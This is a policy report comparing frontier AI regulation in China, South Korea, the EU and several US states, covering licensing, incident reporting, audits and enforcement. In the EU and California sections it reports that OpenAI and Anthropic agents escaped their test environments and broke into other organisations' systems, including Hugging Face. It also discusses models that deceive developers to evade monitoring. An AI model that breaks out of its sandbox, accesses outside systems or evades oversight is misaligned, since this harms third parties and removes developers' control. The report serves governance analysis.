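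Open-weight releases would probably continue. In answers published by IT Home, the commerce ministry promised nearly immediate, automatic licences for open-source AI and said the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain. ChinaTalk notes that the public-domain exemption gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration and the procedures for open-sourcing within a week of the announcement, according to a state-media account cited in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). That speed suggests the process is a formality, although the government could later use it to hold back a model.

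### A licence system or a content control

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says that China's AI industry already works under a licensing regime. "Approval" is more accurate than "licensing", because the CAC decides on services, not developers. The procedure requires tests and lets an official say no, which are the two elements of Carpenter's definition. More than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by the end of June 2026, so reviewing services before launch has not kept the technology from the public.

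China's experience counts against Altman's claim that approval before release would be disastrous, but doesn't refute it. A company can put a few thousand questions to a chatbot in days, while finding out whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen takes specialists and much more time. Chinese models have also remained somewhat behind American ones. A shortage of advanced chips is the more likely reason, but the filing system may have contributed.

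The case for calling it a content control is that influence over public opinion triggers the requirement, the regulator is a censor, and the first group of risks begins with subversion. Some of the other risks, such as discrimination and leaks of personal information, would worry regulators anywhere, and protecting people from them is valuable. But a harmless poetry chatbot may need a filing number, while a model that can break into computer networks doesn't need one if its owner keeps it in-house.

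Judging by the standard, the second description is more accurate for frontier risks. China requires testing and filing before release, but uses them mainly to check the content of models' output. It could add tests for dangerous capabilities without creating a new institution, and its planning agency said in July that it would speed up work on a general AI law. Those tests would still come too late to prevent accidents during training or internal use unless the law also required them earlier.

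### South Korea's compute threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, by contrast requires no approval before release, but imposes safety duties on the developers of the largest models. The duties apply to systems that reach a threshold of 10^26 training operations and meet further conditions about how advanced and how risky they are. Developers of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, have a system for responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

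The ministry can investigate and order a company to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine for disobeying is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. When the act took effect, the ministry said that no Korean model met the threshold. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model from the first section would have none of these safety duties in South Korea, but in China it would need a filing number before opening the model to the public as a chatbot.

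## The European Union's duties and enforcement powers, 2024 to 2026

The European Union's compute threshold is a tenth of South Korea's and it can fine developers far more, but it doesn't require approval before release either. The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, regulated AI by its uses, such as hiring or policing, and had no special rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those after ChatGPT's release. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy wanted to leave such models to codes of conduct. The compromise was a short list of legal duties, with a voluntary code that explains how to meet them.

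The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. Amendments in July 2026 postponed the act's rules for high-risk uses of AI but did not change this timetable. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models. Its head, Lucilla Sioli, pointed out in Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* that the act excludes military uses.

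### What the act requires

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document how it works, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The stricter rules cover models with systemic risk, roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

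The act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of how many people use it, how independently it acts or which tools it can operate.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The 400-billion-parameter model from the first section needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. If pre-training runs at a steady rate for four months, the model passes the 10^25 threshold after about five weeks. The developer already knows this from its plans, so it can't wait until then to notify the Commission. The Commission should usually hear about such a model around the start of pre-training.

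The developer then has four further duties. It must test the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests, in which people try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and reduce any systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". It must protect the model, and the machines that hold it, from attackers. Developers of open-weight models have the same four duties.

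Under these duties, the developer runs the tests, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and releases the model without asking for permission. The Commission can object afterwards. Stan reports that the Commission can also evaluate a model before release, but the developer does not have to wait for the result. An American drug company, by contrast, has to give the FDA a chance to object before its first trial in people.

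### The Code of Practice

The act does not specify which tests are good enough or how long a delay must be to count as undue. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, fills in much of this detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is only for developers of models with systemic risk.

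A developer that signs the safety chapter must write a safety framework covering at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each danger, the framework sets out levels of risk, usually defined by what a model can do, and the safeguards each level requires. It also estimates when the developer expects its models to reach the next level. The framework must be ready within four weeks of the developer notifying the Commission about a model. Signatories promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. This promise is the closest European equivalent to a stop order during training, but the company itself decides whether to stop.

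The signatory must also write a report on each model before releasing it, with the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. The AI Office should get the report by the day of release. A signatory acting in good faith can instead send a shorter version and complete it up to 15 working days later, so a model could be in public use for three weeks before the AI Office has the full report.

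Signatories must also let qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the developer has searched properly and found nobody suitable. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the act itself, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. But the act's articles require testing without specifying who must do it, so a non-signatory could argue that thorough in-house tests are enough. Another weakness is that developers choose the evaluators, much as drug companies choose commercial review boards.

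The code replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines for the first report on each type of incident.

| Incident in which the model was, or probably was, involved | Deadline after the developer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
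| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These deadlines are fairly demanding, although a drug company has only seven days to report an unexpected death in a trial. The bigger problem is that no deadline applies until the developer becomes aware of the incident, so its agents could break into another company's network without triggering one if nobody at the developer notices.

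Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. The code does go beyond the act, which doesn't mention 15-working-day extensions or four-weekly updates. But a company that follows a detailed code at least knows what the regulator expects.

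Meta still has every duty in the act. The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate, and the Commission's guidelines suggest comparing them with the code point by point. The developer should also expect more, and more detailed, requests for information, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Signatories get more trust, and the Commission may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

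### From a question to a fine

Suppose the Commission suspects that the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model has understated the model's ability to break into computers. The AI Office would probably talk to the company first, and could then send a formal request for documents and information. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, list what the company has to provide, set a deadline and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers.

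The Commission can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. It may appoint outside experts to run the tests. The company must provide access through its programming interface or by other technical means, and the Commission can ask for source code. The main weakness of the Chinese test and the European code is that the developer produces most of the evidence, and these powers let the Commission gather its own.

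The Commission can then order three kinds of measures, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*. It can order the company to comply with its ordinary duties, or to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". In the most serious cases, it can order the company to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Before the Commission orders a measure, the AI Office can discuss the problem with the company. If the company offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter, as it often does in competition cases.

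The Commission can fine a company that refuses these measures, even though the act calls them "requests". The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph calculates that Alphabet, Google's parent, could face a fine of more than €9 billion. He gives a lower limit of 1 per cent for withholding information or access, but ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* applies the 3 per cent limit to these offences also.

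To fine a company, the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and let it respond. The company can then appeal to the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

These powers are much greater than those of New York or South Korea, but they mostly concern the European market. A company that withdraws a model from Europe can still sell it in America and use it internally. Nothing in the act expressly lets the Commission stop a training run, whereas the FDA can stop a drug trial by telephone. The Commission might try to stop a run by requiring the developer to reduce a risk, but it would first have to evaluate a model that may be only half trained.

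The AI Office is also small. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, a Commission official told Soares. Those two teams' 72 people were less than a third of the number of inspectors and chemists at the FDA in 1937. The Commission has asked for 38 more people, but the request depends on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early use of the new powers, thinks the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. That is sensible for catastrophic risks, but it would leave less time for dozens of companies that have not published the required summaries of their training data.

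Outsiders may help somewhat. The AI Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with AI developers. Companies that build products on another developer's model can complain that the developer has broken the rules, and Mondaq points out that a well-supported complaint could be the basis for an inquiry.

### The first requests, August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Virkkunen confirmed them publicly on 29 August, which Mondaq mistakenly gives as the date of the requests. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe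 and Asia.

Some of the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor models after release. Others went to companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor discussed the matter informally with the AI Office. Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every developer because it was already in close contact with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission did not name the recipients. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described the letters as a preliminary step that might lead to a formal investigation.

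The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but may not answer it falsely, and it must reply only if the Commission issues a formal decision. Mondaq describes a similar distinction in the AI Act's rules for finished AI systems, but treats requests about models as binding. The Act's text on fines supports that reading because it lets the Commission fine a developer that fails to comply with a request, with no exception for simple ones.

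During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic agents left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Virkkunen called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on 9 October to discuss loss of control. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's account of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and had sent them requests for information.

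It isn't clear whether the October requests were new. Virkkunen had told the panel that the first requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The topics she listed publicly in October were the same as in August. But Bloomberg's sources say the Commission approached both companies about the incidents in October, which suggests a separate set of questions.

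On Friday 6 November the AI Office sent both companies questions about the incidents, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon. It asked how many there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models had caused them. She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If so, fines for late reporting would do little good, and the AI Office would need to ask how developers monitor their agents.

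OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied to the Commission's requests for information by 24 November, according to *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, on the French technology blog KultureGeek. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision might slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. As of early December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation, found that either company had breached the act, or imposed a fine.

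An investigation could take a long time. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X, Elon Musk's social network, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025. The large AI developers release several new models in two years, so a fine that took as long would concern models that few people still use. Binding commitments or an order to reduce a risk could come sooner. The Commission also faces political pressure to be lenient. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced this summer that it was fining Google €890 million under a competition law.

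### Whether the act covers models in testing

The planned investigations depend on whether the act applied to the agents when they escaped. The argument that it did not rests mainly on the act's wording. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a separate article excludes research, testing and development in that period. The act also places its duties on providers, which it defines as companies that put a model on the market. Zhang Ying concludes in a commentary on Huxiu that these definitions create a gap, because the duties to test models and report incidents depend on a model being on the market.

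A Commission official read the act differently, in remarks that Punto Informatico quotes in Italian. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the act begins to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and that this happened with Hugging Face. Under the act, however, a model reaches the market when somebody supplies it for distribution or use in the course of business, and OpenAI did not supply its agents to Hugging Face. The official's reading would also give a developer a duty to assess the risk of an escape only after the escape had happened. It is still attractive as policy, since the research exemption was hardly meant to protect break-ins at other companies.

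Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* mentions another possible route, since the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents did reach real systems, but the act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and these companies were trying to run a simulation. A court would have to stretch the definition to cover a test that reached real systems by accident.

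Bloomberg's sources describe a stronger argument, in which the breach would be a failure to assess risks properly during internal research and the escape would be evidence of that failure. Both companies already sell models with systemic risk in Europe, so they are providers, and their duty to assess risks explicitly includes risks from a model's development. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model as a single product from the start of its main training run. If an escaped agent ran on a model that was already on sale or that the company later released, the Commission could argue that the company's risk assessment for that model should have covered the tests.

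The companies could reply that this makes the research exemption nearly meaningless, because almost every commercial model goes through research first. They could add that the code, which does cover development, is voluntary and cannot extend the law. The Commission's case would be weakest for a model that never leaves the laboratory. Even then, a passage in the act's preamble states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, though the same passage repeats the exception for models used only for research before release.

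That exception may be narrower than it sounds, because it covers only models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. If a company's staff also use an unreleased model every day to write the software behind its products, research is no longer the model's only purpose. Andrš's claim that the act may already bind developers who never sell a model is therefore more convincing for internal deployment than for a cybersecurity test in a sandbox.

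The outcome will depend on the facts as much as on the definitions. The Commission has asked both companies which models were involved in the breaches and whether any organisations based in the EU were affected. If the answers point to released models and European victims, the Commission can avoid the hardest version of the question of whether the act covers testing. OpenAI or Anthropic could also end a case early by offering binding commitments, so that no court would have to decide that question.

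## American state laws on safety plans, incident reports and audits, 2024 to 2026

In August 2024, the month the EU AI Act entered into force, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required more of developers before training than the EU Act does. Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed a milder law a year later. New York and Illinois have since copied much of that law, and Newsom now wants California to adopt several of the duties he vetoed.

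### SB 1047 and the veto

If SB 1047 had become law, it would have covered the trillion-parameter model from the first section, which is above the bill's compute threshold. Before starting training, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft and be able to shut down the training run and every copy under its control. It would also have had to write a safety protocol describing how it would test the model for "critical harm", publish a redacted version and send a copy to the state's Attorney General. Critical harm meant, roughly, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, for example from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure.

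The developer would have had to assess the model before releasing it, or before using it in-house for anything beyond training and testing. It could not have done either if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year from 2026, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

SB 1047 would have let the developer judge for itself whether the risk was unreasonable, so it was not a licensing law. But the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a violation. If the violation caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum would have been $10 million for the first violation and $30 million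 for each later one.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic obtained some amendments and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He argued that a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous, so the bill might give the public a false sense of security.

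He was right that size is an imperfect measure of danger. But the law he signed a year later, the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), has the same compute threshold, and its main duties apply only to companies with high revenues. It acknowledges that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and that more legislation may then be needed. It differs from SB 1047 mainly in that it requires less of the companies it covers.

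### SB 53 and the laws modelled on it

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of researchers to advise the state. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. The report strongly emphasized transparency and reporting, and the following month Wiener expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, to include its findings, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto.

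*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so fast that legislators who act early may lock in bad rules, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety measures but makes them disclose the evidence, so that officials can use what they learn to write better rules later. Carpenter's advice to start with registration and incident reports follows the same logic. But the law is weak on verification, because it requires no audit and does not let the state demand access to a model to test it.

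A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of that state's RAISE Act as amended, has a similar list of subjects for the framework. The framework must explain how the developer identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased weights, uses outside assessors and manages internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law leaves the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable.

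The Illinois act, SB 315, closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In the table, the California column is based on the California Legislature's *SB 53* and the New York column on S. 8828. The Illinois details come from the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* and LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

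| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue at which the main duties apply | Above $500 million a year | Above $500 million a year | Above $500 million a year |
| Duties before release | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | The same, and file a statement about the company | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model |
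| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts | Regularly |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
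| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; Attorney General also receives incident reports |
| Who seeks penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |

None of the three laws requires approval. In California and New York, a developer can publish its report on a model when it releases the model, so officials may have no time to read the report first. Internal use and lending a model to outsiders for testing don't count as deployment. A company that keeps its best model in-house therefore has to give the state only the periodic summaries and any incident reports about that model.

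New York legislators passed a stronger version of the state's law in June 2025. It banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and on 27 March 2026 she signed the amendment that replaced its text, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Legislators in both California and New York voted to ban unreasonably risky releases, but both governors insisted on a disclosure law instead.

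The amended act added one duty that SB 53 lacks. A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. The requirement is weaker than a licence because the statement covers only matters such as the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, and the act gives officials no grounds to refuse a complete one. A developer that never files can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The state has opened its registration portal, but a spokesperson would not explain how it would act against companies that fail to register, The Paypers reported.

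New York may do more verification than its RAISE Act requires. A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review safety frameworks. However, the Act doesn't require developers to give the centre access to unreleased models, so the centre will probably need developers' cooperation to evaluate them.

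In both California and New York, the Attorney General can seek a penalty when a large developer breaks its own framework. This makes previously voluntary promises enforceable, which is an improvement, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A vague framework is hard to break, and New York lets a developer rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

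The first public dispute over SB 53 was about vague wording in a company's safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods.

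### Which incidents count

The states want to learn from accidents, but their definition of a critical safety incident leaves out most of them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act list four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
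- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception doesn't count.

A developer would therefore not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody was hurt, even if the model was the most capable in the world. The EU's code of practice gives signatories five days to report such a theft.

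In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No injuries were reported and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but lawyers could dispute whether they deceived the company and whether the attack showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Newsom later asked his advisers whether to widen the definition to cover recently reported incidents, which suggests that his office doubted the law already covered them.

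New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The National Law Review advises companies not to wait for an investigation to end, since they can amend a report later. California and New York also require a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

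The public has not seen any official data on these incidents. California's first annual summary is due from 1 January 2027 and New York's a year later. Both will be anonymous and aggregated. Because there are so few large developers, officials may have to omit much detail to avoid identifying companies.

California has also announced no penalties under SB 53. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Both grounds are much older than SB 53. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from them, the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported.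 OpenAI says that every major AI lab has found the same problem. No court has tested the allegations.

The lawsuit shows how little the state could learn from routine reports. Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those cases. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes this as an accusation of stonewalling, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Under a broader definition of an incident, OpenAI would have had to report many of these cases to the state without a subpoena.

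### Registered and credentialed auditors

Of the three states, only Illinois makes developers hire an outside auditor. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure to independent verification. The verification is fairly narrow, however. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), so a developer could write a framework that accepts too much risk, follow it carefully and still pass.

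California has taken the opposite approach by regulating auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 makes registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 for anyone who audits whether a company's controls on an AI system satisfy state law. According to Mondaq, an auditor may not:

- take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity;
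- evaluate its own earlier work;
- assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit.

An audit report must describe the results, the audit's limitations, any remedies for the faults it found, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. The auditor must keep its records for at least ten years. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state's Government Operations Agency can remove it from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

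SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary credential for auditors, called "independent verification organisation". To earn it, an auditor must show that it can assess the risks of an AI system, which is harder than checking that a company has the right paperwork. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider whether the auditor has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and remains free of the company's control. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a credential, for instance after a misleading audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity.

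Each credentialed organisation will report annually on its methods and on funding changes that could affect its independence. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill gave the job to a new AI standards and safety commission. The final law uses the existing agency, which avoids the cost of a new one.

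Both laws are voluntary for developers. SB 813 explicitly does not make an audit a condition of building or releasing a model, and an auditor's credential does not mean that the state endorses the models that auditor has checked. A developer may still want an audit, because a court can consider it if someone later sues over harm. The legislature seems to think that a state needs a supply of trustworthy auditors before it can require audits. That is sensible, although Illinois will require its first audits a year before California requires auditors to register.

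### What Newsom's experts recommended

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom brought some of their deadlines forward. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directs the agency to publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline, and to start on the auditor register by 1 December 2027.

The order also asked for advice on four possible changes to the law. Three would require large developers to accept verification organisations working inside their laboratories, have their safety frameworks and risk assessments independently checked, and build a "kill switch" that an outsider regularly tests. The fourth would adopt the wider definition of an incident. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) named four advisers: Jason Goldman,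 Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The agency had 59 days to make its recommendations, whereas the group that Newsom convened in 2024 took about nine months.

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom presented it in Washington two days later. It recommends that the state set minimum standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The state would license verification organisations and could revoke their licences. These organisations would design tests based on the standards, get sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings.

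The deadline for reporting a critical incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Contractors and former employees would get whistleblower protection.

The state could also order a developer to halt a model if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency, the order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards.

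This order would be the closest American equivalent for AI of the FDA's clinical hold, but officials could use it far less often because California would need compelling evidence of an emergency, which a clinical hold doesn't require. That evidence may be hard to get from a company that doesn't understand what its own agents are doing. The order would also come too late if someone had already published or stolen the model's weights. It would be most useful against a developer that knows about a danger and refuses to act.

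Another recommendation would let the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. That figure would help officials follow the trend but would be a poor basis for a limit, because it doesn't show how many decisions people still make, and a model may need very little computing power to make a few important decisions.

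Several of the proposals, including regular outside checks and proof that a developer can shut its models down, resemble SB 1047. The shutdown order goes further than SB 1047, under which the Attorney General would have had to go to court. None of the recommendations has legal force yet. According to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, Newsom said on 23 November that his staff had drafted a bill, and he asked legislators to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators return on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), so the proposals could survive even if legislators miss Newsom's deadline.

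### Who should pay the auditor

SB 813 lets a verification organisation accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But a company that dislikes an honest report can still hire a different organisation the next year. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", CalMatters reported. Commercial review boards in medical research have the same problem, and one of them approved a fake trial.

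Invented figures show how strong the pressure could be. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from its only client and expects five more years of work. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, honesty costs the auditor on average

0.30 × 5 × $2 million = $3 million

An auditor that writes a lenient report instead loses the whole $10 million if the state finds out and revokes its credential. Revocation therefore deters leniency only if the chance of getting caught is above 30 per cent. An auditor with five such clients would lose $50 million, so a chance above 6 per cent would be enough. Revocation is a weaker threat in frontier AI than in ordinary accounting, because there are few large developers and an auditor may depend on one or two of them. The state would also have to repeat some of the tests itself to have a realistic chance of catching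 a lenient auditor.

Newsom's experts suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. There is good evidence from pollution control that this can help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, describes an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors as usual. Others got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might recheck the measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and their plants reduced their pollution.

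The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. Repeating a measurement is also easier at a chimney than on an AI model, where two competent teams may disagree about whether a capability is dangerous. But assignment would at least remove auditors' fear of losing a client, and it would cost the state little if developers still paid the fees. The state should let a developer reject an auditor for poor security or too little expertise.

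Assigning auditors would not enlarge the pool of experts. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, and regulators need people who understand the industry. AB 1405's 12-month rule applies to people who have left a developer, but an auditor who hopes to join one may be just as reluctant to offend it.

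### Different rules in different states

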